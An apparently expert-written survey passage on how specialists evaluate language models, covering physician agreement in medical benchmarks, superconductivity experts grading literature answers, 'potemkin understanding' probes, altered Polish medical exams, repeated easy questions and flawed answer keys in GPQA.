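HealthBench also reports macro F1, which gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones. Across topics, macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, while raw agreement ranged from 70% to 81%. The macro F1 range is probably why OpenAI describes agreement between physicians as 55% to 75%. We can't determine which group of physicians agreed more by comparing a kappa from one study with an agreement rate from another.

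### Clinicians and automated judges in Rwanda

Because physicians are expensive and inconsistent, many researchers have a model grade the answers. In MedQADE, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority almost as well as a physician did (kappa of 0.694 versus 0.709). *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results in Rwanda, where the judges needed some knowledge of local conditions.

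The questions came from Rwandan community health workers, and the answers from five models and local clinicians. Six general practitioners with three to five years' experience rated about 3,000 answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. Two of them scored each answer independently, then discussed any criterion where their scores differed by more than one point. Five models rated the same answers. The best, Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025, gave scores equivalent to the practitioners' on only four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 generally gave lower scores than the practitioners, and Gemini 2.5 Pro higher ones.

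The clinicians found bias based on age, gender, ethnicity or social status in some answers, but all five models gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding it. Combining the models' scores into a "jury" didn't help, because the scores hardly differed.

The Rwandan clinicians may have seen bias where there was none, since the study had no standard independent of their judgement. In the Kenyan study *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a panel rated clinicians' answers 4.86 out of 5 for avoiding demographic bias and models' answers 4.91 to 4.94. The Kenyan answers may have been less biased, or the panel may have had a different idea of bias. But the Rwandan clinicians were chosen for their knowledge of local healthcare, and the models' perfect scores are not a good reason to overrule them.

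Pairs of models agreed more than pairs of clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53 compared with 0.32. The average between a model and a clinician was 0.22. The models' higher agreement is not good evidence that they were more accurate, because they agreed almost perfectly on the criterion where they probably did worst.

Automated judges may have done better in HealthBench because its criteria are specific and need only a yes or no. Google Research found that raters of health answers agreed more, and worked faster, with precise yes-or-no questions than with rating scales. A question such as "Does the answer give the dose?" depends less on a rater's local knowledge or opinions than a general question about bias does.

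### Does the AI label change the verdict?

The Rwandan clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher rating than the models' answers. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, but the clinicians' answers may also have suited local conditions better. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only the stated author of a piece of advice.

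HealthTap's *Can advice generated by AI shape doctors' diagnoses?* describes such an experiment, published in 2021. The researchers gave chest X-rays, short case histories and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from AI. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI, which is under-attribution, since the advice was no worse. The other physicians did not rate it lower.

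*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (*Bioengineer.org*, October 2026) reports a more recent randomised study that also found no penalty for AI advice. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human.

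Physicians may have become used to AI, but whether the advice fell within their own specialty could also explain the results of both experiments. Radiologists reading X-rays were judging advice about their own work, and could more easily rely on their own opinion instead. The physicians outside radiology did not penalize AI-labelled advice even in 2021, when models were far weaker. The internists of 2026 were in a similar position, since physicians usually request consultations on matters outside their own specialty. Giving specialists AI-labelled advice in their own field today would test this explanation.

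Some reported penalties fall on people who use AI rather than on the advice it gives. Medical Economics' *Physicians who use AI face a ‘competence penalty,’ Johns Hopkins study finds* (2025) reports that physicians thought less of colleagues who relied on AI to make decisions. The penalty shrank, but did not disappear, when the colleague used AI only to verify a decision. An internist could therefore accept AI advice and still think less of a specialist who relied on it.

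Physicians can treat the two labels equally and still judge the advice poorly. In the 2021 experiment, wrong advice made both groups' diagnoses less accurate, whichever label it carried.

### When a majority helps and when it hides the right answer

Pooling judgments can help physicians, as it helped the lawyers who compared documents. In HealthBench, a disagreement rate of 22.5% would arise if each physician were independently wrong on 13% of cases. A majority of three such physicians would be wrong on about 5%. Averaging their judgments also evens out differences in strictness, though these were small in HealthBench.

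By the same arithmetic, a majority vote does worse than a single physician when each panel member is more likely than not to miss a problem. Suppose each physician has a 40% chance of noticing that the Accutane answer lacks the instruction to stop. A majority of nine physicians would notice it only about 27% of the time. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the nine would notice, but a majority vote would usually discard that observation.

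A majority vote is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether an answer is clear or relevant, since dissent on those questions may only reflect taste. It is riskier when one physician reports a specific danger or error. The others can usually check the claim much more easily than they could have found the problem themselves, so it makes sense to show them the objection before counting votes.

The Rwandan clinicians did discuss their larger disagreements, and this may have corrected some oversights. It may also have led some to give up a correct verdict because a colleague or supervisor sounded surer. Williams and colleagues did not record how the scores changed, so nobody can tell which happened more often. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend that benchmarks keep every physician's verdict, so that researchers can tell whether a model made a mistake or agreed with a minority of physicians.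 Most HealthBench cases have only two physicians, so when they disagree, researchers can't tell which of them holds the minority view.

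## Superconductivity specialists questioning models about their own literature

Twelve physicists who study high-temperature superconductors helped test whether AI systems could answer questions about the field's literature, including its disputes. Physicians who disagree about an answer can often look up a guideline, but these physicists have none for their biggest question, which is why the materials superconduct at all.

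A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. The superconductors known before 1986 worked only within about 25 degrees of absolute zero (−273 °C). That year physicists discovered the first of the cuprates, which are ceramics of copper, oxygen and other elements. Some cuprates superconduct at up to about −140 °C. In ordinary superconductors, atomic vibrations bind electrons into pairs, which then move without resistance. Electrons also pair up in cuprates, but physicists do not agree on what binds them. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine candidate mechanisms. The evidence comes from more than a dozen measurement techniques, and a result from one family of cuprates may not hold in another.

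Superconductivity is a hard test for a model because physicists have not reached a consensus on many questions, so the model can't simply repeat one. It has to identify which claims physicists have settled, which they have abandoned, and which experiments bear on which theory.

### Twelve specialists and six systems

For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) started from 15 review articles that the specialists recommended. They collected the papers these reviews cited, added 28 more recent ones, and used a language model to separate experiments from theory. The 1,726 experimental papers became the library. The specialists also wrote 67 questions with answers. Some questions had widely agreed answers, while others concerned conflicting measurements or rival theories.

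Six systems answered the questions in December 2024, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 and Perplexity, a search assistant, could use the web. NotebookLM and a custom system that the researchers built around Gemini 1.5 Flash worked from the library. The custom system could also retrieve figures.

The specialists graded each answer as bad (0), acceptable (1) or good (2) on four criteria:

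- **Balance:** it gives the competing views where the field disagrees.
- **Completeness:** it leaves out no known experimental facts.
- **Concision:** it is brief and clear.
- **Evidence:** it relies on trustworthy experiments and cites them.

Nine specialists graded the text, each taking some of the questions, and two graded the relevance of images. Guo and colleagues kept a grade only if the same specialist had graded all six systems on that question and criterion, so a strict grader could not lower the scores of just one system. The researchers did not report how often two specialists agreed. The rubric had no separate criterion for correctness, so a specialist who spotted a false statement had to decide which criterion it fell under.

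The specialists did not see the systems' names, but the blinding was probably imperfect. The published NotebookLM answers refer to "the provided sources" and present several perspectives under headings. A specialist could easily have recognised the system from one question to the next and guessed that it was using the library.

### Results by criterion

The table shows where the two library systems differed significantly from the four web systems.

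| | NotebookLM | Custom system |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Better than all four | Better than Perplexity and Claude |
| Completeness | Better than all four | No significant difference |
| Concision | Worse than GPT-4o, Perplexity and Claude | No significant difference |
| Evidence | Better than all four | Better than Claude, worse than the other three |

Guo and colleagues describe NotebookLM as marginally better on concision, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, call it the least succinct of the six. The table follows the later account, which also fits NotebookLM's long published answers. The table's evidence result for the custom system is inferred from the significance tests, which do not give the direction of a difference. NotebookLM scored highest, and the custom system's scores were further from NotebookLM's than those of GPT-4o,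 Perplexity or Gemini.

Guo and colleagues conclude that answers improved when they were grounded in the curated papers. NotebookLM's results fit this, but the custom system had the same library and gained little from it, which the researchers attribute to its simple text search. The researchers also helped NotebookLM by telling it to summarise the major points of view, which is close to what the balance criterion rewards, and by giving it a glossary of materials and technical terms. The web systems may also have been unable to read 961 of the 1,726 papers, which were not openly available, so a low mark for completeness could reflect a paywall more than a lack of understanding.

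### One question and ten lines of evidence

One of the specialists' questions was "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?"

Physicists "dope" a cuprate by changing its composition to add or remove mobile electrons. According to the quantum critical point theory, a cuprate at absolute zero would change from one phase to another at a particular level of doping. Fluctuations between the two phases would disturb the electrons even at much higher temperatures. This could explain why cuprates are strange metals when they are not superconducting, and perhaps why they superconduct.

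The specialists expected a full answer to mention ten kinds of evidence, which look unrelated unless one understands what the theory predicts. For example, the fluctuations should make electrons behave as if they were heavier. This should produce a peak in the material's heat capacity at low temperature. It should also show up in quantum oscillations, ripples in a material's properties as the magnetic field changes, which physicists use to calculate the electrons' effective mass. The Hall effect, a sideways voltage in a magnetic field, should show the number of mobile charges per copper atom rising from x to 1 + x, where x is the doping. Electrical resistance should stay proportional to temperature down to very low temperatures. The list also included kinks in ultrasound measurements and a large thermoelectric voltage.

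NotebookLM wrote more than 600 words despite a prompt for a concise answer. It mentioned the resistance, the peak in heat capacity and a change in the Hall effect, and described three views of what the critical point might be. It left out other evidence, including quantum oscillations, ultrasound and the thermoelectric voltage. A reader from another field would be unlikely to notice these omissions, because the answer is well organised and presents the question as open.

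The answer also doesn't explain the discrepancy between the critical doping it gives, about 0.19, and the evidence it cites, a heat-capacity peak at about 0.23 in one particular compound. The critical doping may differ between compounds, but a sceptical colleague would probably ask about the discrepancy.

The custom system covered much the same evidence but added that magnetic correlations in cuprates with electrons removed do not grow without limit near the supposed critical point, which is a problem for the theory. The question had asked only for supporting evidence, so including counterevidence is a good sign.

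According to Guo and colleagues, the systems missed key papers in the library that did not explicitly mention quantum critical points. They take this as a sign that the models match words and struggle to recognise implicit connections between concepts. For the custom system, the fault may instead lie with the search program, which picked the passages most similar to the question and gave them to the model to answer from. If the search never found the papers on quantum oscillations, the answer is little evidence of whether the model would have recognised their relevance. A fairer test would be to give the model one of those papers and ask whether it bears on the theory.

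### Which questions were revealing

Questions with a definite answer did little to expose shallow competence. All six systems answered satisfactorily when asked at what doping one lanthanum-based cuprate undergoes a "Lifshitz transition", a change in the arrangement of its electrons' energy states.

Questions about competing explanations were more revealing, especially when the answer had to say which experiment could distinguish them. One question was about the pairing symmetry of cuprates. In s-wave pairing, the simplest kind, electrons pair equally strongly in every direction. In d-wave pairing, the strength varies with direction and falls to zero in some directions, where the function that describes the pairs changes sign. Many experiments measure only the strength, so they cannot detect the sign change. Experiments on rings that cross the boundaries between three crystals can, because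 such a ring traps half the usual unit of magnetic flux if the sign changes.

NotebookLM made this distinction and correctly concluded that the evidence strongly favours d-wave pairing. But it also cited neutron scattering as evidence for pairing of equal strength in one cuprate. The specialists marked this as false because neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry and none of the cited papers mentioned the technique. Two of those papers were not about cuprates. The answer also cited early evidence for s-wave pairing in cuprates with added electrons, although later papers in the library had overturned it.

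This last mistake shows one reason balance is hard to grade. Someone who does not know the history of the dispute may give an answer credit for including an abandoned view, so a specialist grading for balance has to know which disagreements are unresolved.

The specialists also wanted the systems to read figures. One question asked about the size of vortices, the narrow tubes in which a magnetic field passes through a cuprate superconductor. The expected answer used a 2002 microscope image whose scale bar shows that the disturbance around a vortex is surprisingly wide, at about 100 ångströms (10 billionths of a metre). Neither of the systems that could supply images found it. Another question concerned the Nernst effect, a voltage that appears when heat flows through a material in a magnetic field. The specialists wanted the systems to notice from a graph that the signal persists well above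 the temperature at which superconductivity disappears, which may mean that traces of superconductivity survive there.

Eun-Ah Kim, a Cornell physicist who worked on the study, said in The Cornell Daily Sun article *‘AI is, at its heart and best, a tool’* (2026) that experts have to look at the figures first. This lets them form their own view of the data before adopting the authors' interpretation. The custom system chose its images largely by their captions, so it depended on that interpretation.

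### How scientists change their minds during a session

The NASA scientists who questioned a model about their own papers also preferred questions that required judgement. Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted 188 questions from both phases of that study into 11 types. Only 9 were requests to confirm a fact, while 57 were requests to criticise a study's reasoning or to compare and improve methods.

Those scientists paid close attention to technical detail. One question was about how researchers had measured the performance of some microphones before using them. The answer correctly named four kinds of measurement but left out details such as the frequency and sound pressure of the calibration. The experts thought that leaving these out would mislead a reader, because the results depend on those conditions. In another answer, the model expanded "BVI noise", the sound of a helicopter blade hitting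 the swirling air left by another blade, as "Boundary Value Problem" noise, and then discussed the wrong kind of sound source.

The scientists adjusted their expectations as they used the system. Many began by comparing it with ChatGPT or other commercial models, then learned what this much smaller model could and couldn't do. Some also revised their first judgements. One, after getting an unexpected answer, decided that the wording of the question might have been partly responsible.

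This willingness to reconsider makes scientists less likely to underrate a model's understanding, but it also makes their verdicts harder to compare. A scientist whose expectations have dropped may be pleased late in a session by an answer that would have disappointed them at the start. The scientists' preferences also differed, with some asking for full technical detail and others calling the same amount verbose.

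Neither study allowed a real conversation. The NASA team generated the answers before each session, and Guo and colleagues graded only first replies. Several of the superconductivity specialists reported that answers improved in follow-up exchanges. The model may have been capable of more than its first reply showed, but the specialist may also have supplied the missing idea. For example, asking "What about quantum oscillations?" reveals that they are relevant. Asking what other evidence would count for or against the theory would be more informative, because the model would have to identify that evidence itself.

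### Whose standard the specialists applied

The earlier study *Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023) shows how much such verdicts depend on the person giving them. Ten experts in subjects from toxicology to opera each wrote five common and five niche questions, and rated answers from early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and YouChat, a search chatbot. Coherence averaged 4.5 out of 5. For accuracy, 111 of the 200 answers got one of the top two ratings and 38 got one of the bottom two. Answers to the niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower than answers to the common ones, so an obscure question is not necessarily a good test.

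The experts' standards for accuracy differed widely. A neuroscientist rated an answer completely accurate even though it cited an article that neither she nor the researchers could find. A linguist gave 2 out of 5 to an answer that described the matter as controversial and that some other linguists would accept. The linguist may have been right, but a specialist's own side in a dispute can affect a grade.

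The same could have happened with the cuprates, where most specialists have defended a position for years. Guo and colleagues tried to choose questions that covered a range of views. But the specialists were also co-authors, and members of the research team had written at least four of the 15 reviews from which the library grew. An answer based on that library may have looked balanced to them partly because it reflected the literature as they see it. So few people can grade such answers that a fully independent panel would be hard to find. A partial remedy would be to have specialists from opposing camps grade the same answers and report where they disagree.

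The 67 questions also reflect what the specialists found interesting. They are a good test of whether a system can handle the field's open problems, but they are not a sample of what new graduate students would ask, so the grades don't measure how useful the systems would be to them.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their results are out of date and that the test is hard to repeat on newer models because it needs expert graders. By the time they wrote the paper in 2025, some of the specialists had noticed that newer models handled text better, though the team had the impression that these models still could not retrieve graphs of data. Cheng and colleagues later had language models rate how strongly each of about 18,000 highly cited papers supported each of the nine mechanisms. The combined ratings matched much of what specialists already believe, such as the close link between neutron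 experiments and magnetic explanations of pairing. This task was easier because the models did not have to decide which mechanism was right.

Models have improved greatly at physics problems with definite answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that models had nearly saturated the leading benchmarks. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) also reports strong results on such problems, but notes that AI agents do not yet seem to share physicists' "taste" in what makes a problem interesting.

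## Tests that ask a model to use a concept it has explained

The superconductivity specialists' most revealing questions needed experts to write and grade them. A simpler test is to ask a model to explain a concept and then use it. Mancoridis and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't.

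A person who could give that explanation would be very unlikely to make that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors. They explain why exams that work for people can miss it.

### Why two questions can be enough for people

Suppose a library calls a loan "dormant" if the book is overdue and no other reader has requested it. New staff might misread this rule to mean that any overdue loan is dormant, that any unrequested loan is dormant, or that either condition is enough. The table shows how someone using each reading, and an imaginary model, would classify three loans, with mistakes in bold.

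| Loan | Correct rule | "Overdue" only | "Unrequested" only | Either condition | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue, requested | Not dormant | **Dormant** | Not dormant | **Dormant** | Not dormant |
| On time, unrequested | Not dormant | Not dormant | **Dormant** | **Dormant** | Not dormant |
| Overdue, unrequested | Dormant | Dormant | Dormant | Dormant | **Not dormant** |

The first two loans are enough to test the staff. Anyone on the staff who misreads the rule will get at least one of them wrong, so those who get both right must have the correct rule. The third loan adds nothing to the staff test because they all get it right, but the model gets it wrong after getting the first two right. Perhaps the model never classifies a loan as dormant, or perhaps its error came from the way the date was written.

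Mancoridis and colleagues state the idea generally. An interpretation f of a concept gives the value 1 to every piece of text that it counts as a valid use of the concept, and 0 to the rest. Let c be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is the smallest set for which this holds:

if f is in H, and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c

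In the library example, H contains the correct rule and the three misreadings, and S contains the first two loans. A model's interpretation, f, may lie outside H. The model has potemkin understanding if f agrees with the correct rule, c, on every case in S but differs from it on some other case. Each case the model gets wrong is called a "potemkin".

Passing a human exam shows that a model understands a concept only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. The logic is sound, but applying it requires a complete list of the ways people misunderstand a concept, and nobody has one for even a simple concept. For their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that a correct definition is a keystone, meaning it is enough to show that a person understands the concept. They reasoned that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus.

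### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept. The researchers marked the definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them.

The models then did three kinds of task. In classification, they labelled examples as fitting the concept or not. The examples included lines from recent poetry competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases. In generation, the models wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing an unfinished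 haiku.

The table gives the share of tasks that the models got wrong after defining the concept correctly. The rows for the three fields are simple averages over the seven models.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Published overall rate | 28% | 40% | 40% |

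Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rates so that guessing would score 100%, which is why they report 55% overall instead of 28%. The table shows the rates before doubling, so guessing would score 50% in the first column.

The differences between fields suggest that some of these errors were not misunderstandings. The models recognised examples more accurately in game theory than in any other field, but it was also the field where they were worst at writing them. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 82% of the games correctly but failed every time it had to write one. The writing tasks were demanding. One required a table of payoffs with nine outcomes, an exact number of which had to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A model that understood Pareto optimality could still fail this task by miscounting.

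The models had the opposite problem with biases. Psychologists usually accepted the examples the models wrote, but the models often disagreed with psychologists about the Reddit posts. Whether a post shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement, and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the 35% may be reasonable disagreement.

### Whether a model agrees with itself

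Mancoridis and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models misunderstood concepts consistently or contradicted themselves. They asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it fitted the concept. For instance, a model might offer a pair of words as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and later answer that it wasn't one.

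The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did so in 2% or less. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments of its own examples were no better than chance.

Even a non-expert can tell that a model has made a mistake somewhere if its answers contradict each other, but a model with a consistent misconception will pass this test. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself but misclassified 24% of the examples in the main experiment. Its errors were concentrated in the psychological biases (41%, compared with 9% for game theory), so it may have had a stable misconception of the biases or just a different opinion from the psychologists.

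A second automated test used models that had answered a textbook-style question correctly. Each model wrote five related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had them insert a subtle error into an answer before marking it. The mark differed from the expected one in 31% of cases. One question involved two people, A and B, where A's father's grandfather was the brother of B's mother's grandfather. Claude correctly answered that A and B were third cousins, then marked that answer as incorrect.

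Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because it leaves out cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. It is a lower bound on mistakes, but it could overstate misunderstanding because it also includes slips in answering or marking and failed attempts to insert an error.

### Slips, people and newer models

The theory treats a model as having one fixed interpretation of a concept, but a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. A single wrong answer may therefore be a slip, and asking again is a way to check. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports this check on people, who answered everyday reasoning questions such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if Ali faces it and then turns right. When people were retested on questions they had missed, their new answers were moderately consistent with their first ones, so people's wrong answers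 are also a mixture of slips and settled mistakes.

People can also define things that they can't use. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and that the potemkin study never gave its tasks to people. The missing human test is a serious gap, because the claim that no human would answer as the models did rests on examples and intuition. The post still guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time. The 20% understates how often the models failed, because the post halves the error rates for classification, generation and editing, when the study had doubled only the classification rates.

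Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated that one definition might be too little evidence. They simulated stricter keystones, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that this only modestly improved how often it got all ten further examples right. But that is a hard standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only 35% of the time.

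Newer models may also do better, but nobody seems to have rerun Mancoridis and colleagues' tests on models from 2026. The group does not seem to have published a reply to these objections. A related study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), found that models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but had trouble noticing that a definition was incomplete and rejected some correct definitions. Recognising a good definition should be one of the easier tasks for a model trained on so many, so this is some evidence that the problem persisted after 2025.

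### Altered medical exams in Poland

A multiple-choice question gives away information. A candidate can rule out implausible options or notice that one of them combines two others. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered questions to remove such help. They started with about 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and altered 68% of them in one of four ways:

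- Some questions list numbered statements about a topic, such as the complications of chemotherapy, and offer options like "1 and 2" or "3 only". The altered version drops the options, and the model must name every true statement.
- Others include options like "answers A and B are correct". One asks what six-month-old babies can do. The altered version removes these combined options and lets the model choose several answers.
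- In a third group, "none of the answers is correct" replaces the right answer. A question that describes a direct inguinal hernia, for example, no longer offers that diagnosis.
- The last group becomes open-ended. One describes a woman with heavy periods, fatigue and an enlarged womb, and the model must come up with anaemia and fibroids by itself.

Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from 2026, was the best of the 21 models. Its average score on the first three groups fell from 77% to 47%. The table shows its results on the Polish-language final exam for medical graduates.

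| Alteration | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name all the true statements | 84% | 63% |
| Choose all the correct answers | 83% | 55% |
| "None of the answers is correct" | 88% | 53% |

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of this fall. Lasik and colleagues asked several models to pick out the original wording of exam questions from altered copies. The models did about as well on the 2015 and 2020 exams as on the 2026 exam, which should have been too recent for them to have seen. A web search found most questions from one edition of the graduates' exam, but usually without the answers.

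The altered questions may be harder, though. A model that judges single statements correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all three statements in a set right 73% of the time and all five in a larger set right 59% of the time. Its score would fall even if the original options had given it no help. The study has no scores from physicians on the altered questions, so we can't tell how much a competent person's score would also have fallen.

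A model can also score well on the "none of the answers" group by always choosing "none", because it is always right. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, scored 33% on the original questions in the Polish graduates' exam and 61% on the altered ones. Lasik and colleagues found that it tended to choose "none". Adding questions that offer "none" as a wrong answer would penalise this tendency.

Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63% on the open-ended questions, which suggests that it knew a considerable amount without seeing answer options. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded these answers. To check its grading, six medical experts graded a sample of answers from four other models, and the researchers dropped one expert whose verdicts didn't fit with the others'. DeepSeek accepted 270 of the remaining 743 answers and the experts accepted 220, with agreement of 0.65 as measured by kappa. The open-ended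 scores may therefore be a little too high. A senior physician reviewed cases where an expert had disagreed with a group of AI judges, and found that the experts usually penalised medical terms that do not exist, while the AI judges usually did not.

The study left out the leading commercial models, so its scores say little about the best systems of December 2026.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

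The third library loan was useless for testing staff because nobody would get it wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions of roughly this kind and gave it to 18 recent models. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those at the front have no steam.

The researchers, who work at Google, wrote questions that looked too easy for an advanced model to get wrong, and kept those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed names, word order or layout but needed the same skill. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them got right. The final test has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants.

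Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each question in a family. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six right answers give 15/15, or 1, but five give 5/15, or one-third. A family's score is the product of the figures for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 1 to one-third.

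| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. A drop like this comes largely from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions.

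Repeating each question helps separate slips from settled mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and would be right four times in a row on 97.5% of questions, so it made very few random slips and failed the same few questions nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

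Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually had trouble with just that one and answered the other three correctly every time. This resembles the pattern that Mancoridis and colleagues warned about, since a person who misunderstood the task would probably fail several of the questions. But different models also tended to fail the same question, as 15 of the 18 models did in one family about spatial reasoning. That question may have been harder than the others, although it had passed the researchers' checks.

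Most of the failures also had little to do with concepts. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting overlapping keys on a ring, and a model that does this probably knows what counting is. The failures more relevant to understanding are the 8% of wrong answers in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. In some of these, the researchers had changed the crucial condition of a well-known riddle, and the model gave the textbook answer anyway.

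The test does not show that people are more reliable than models. People answered only the original questions, once each, and got 90.8% right. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. They would probably do better than that, but nobody measured it. The researchers attributed all 50 wrong human answers to human error rather than to flaws in the questions, and nobody would conclude from those answers that the people couldn't count or read. The questions also aren't typical of everyday use, because the researchers chose ones that made models fail.

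Newer models were clearly improving. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the stricter measure, while its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%.

### What the probes cost an expert

These probes are much quicker than carrying out a research idea, which took about a hundred hours. They also let an expert give exactly the same test to several models, unlike questions made up during an open dialogue.

| Probe | What a pass makes unlikely | What the expert has to provide |
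|---|---|---|
| Using a concept after explaining it | The model only recited a definition | True and false examples, and a judgement of whatever the model writes |
| Judging its own examples | The model's idea of the concept changes from one answer to the next | Nothing, unless the expert wants to know which answer was wrong |
| Altering an exam question | The model relied on clues in the options | A new answer key, and grading if the question is open-ended |
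| Repeating a question | The model was lucky | Nothing beyond the original answer |
| Asking variants | The model depended on one wording | Several versions, and a check that each has the intended answer |

Altering questions can take almost no manual work. Lasik and colleagues used a program to select 26,077 exam questions for alteration by searching for phrases such as "answers A and B are correct", and most of the answer keys followed automatically. Experts spent most of their effort checking the grading of open-ended answers.

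Good variants are hard to write because a small change can make a question ambiguous or unintentionally alter its answer. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left after people tried the original questions, then discarded 115 of them because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong answers, variants that had drifted from the original, or problems with the automatic grading. An expert who writes five variants in an afternoon and shows them to no one will probably make similar errors and may attribute them to the model.

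An expert with little time can write two questions whose answers differ for a reason the expert understands well, and ask each several times. The optics specialist at NASA could ask which colour of light focuses closest to a diffractive lens (red) and which focuses closest to an ordinary glass lens (blue). A model that gives the more familiar answer to both will get one wrong.

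## Answer keys in which the experts were wrong

An expert who writes a test question also writes its answer, which is sometimes wrong. A model that gives the right answer then loses the mark, and people who read its score will think it understands less than it does.

### How often specialists matched the key

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Writers who had doctorates in their subjects, or were studying for them, supplied each question with an answer and an explanation. A specialist in the same field tried the question, read the explanation and suggested changes, and another specialist tried the revised version. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried it with unrestricted web access. Writers earned bonuses when specialists got a question right and outsiders got it wrong,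 so they had a financial incentive to write answers that other specialists would accept.

The specialists matched the key 65% of the time, and the outsiders matched it 34% of the time, despite spending over half an hour per question on average. An adjustment raises the specialists' figure to 74%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) says this adjustment leaves out questions the specialists later found flawed, but Rein and colleagues, the original source, say it discounts clear mistakes that the specialists recognised as their own. By the original account, the specialists blamed themselves for between a quarter and a third of their misses, depending on how the discount works.

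That leaves about a quarter of cases in which a specialist disagreed with the key and did not admit to a clear mistake. Many of these were probably the specialist's fault. In others, the question may have been ambiguous or the key wrong, but we can't tell how many from the 65%, because it reflects both the specialists' errors and the writers'.

The GPQA Diamond subset guards against wrong answer keys by keeping only the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. A wrong key can remain only if both specialists independently chose the same wrong option as the question's writer. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 39%.

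### Questions chosen because models missed them

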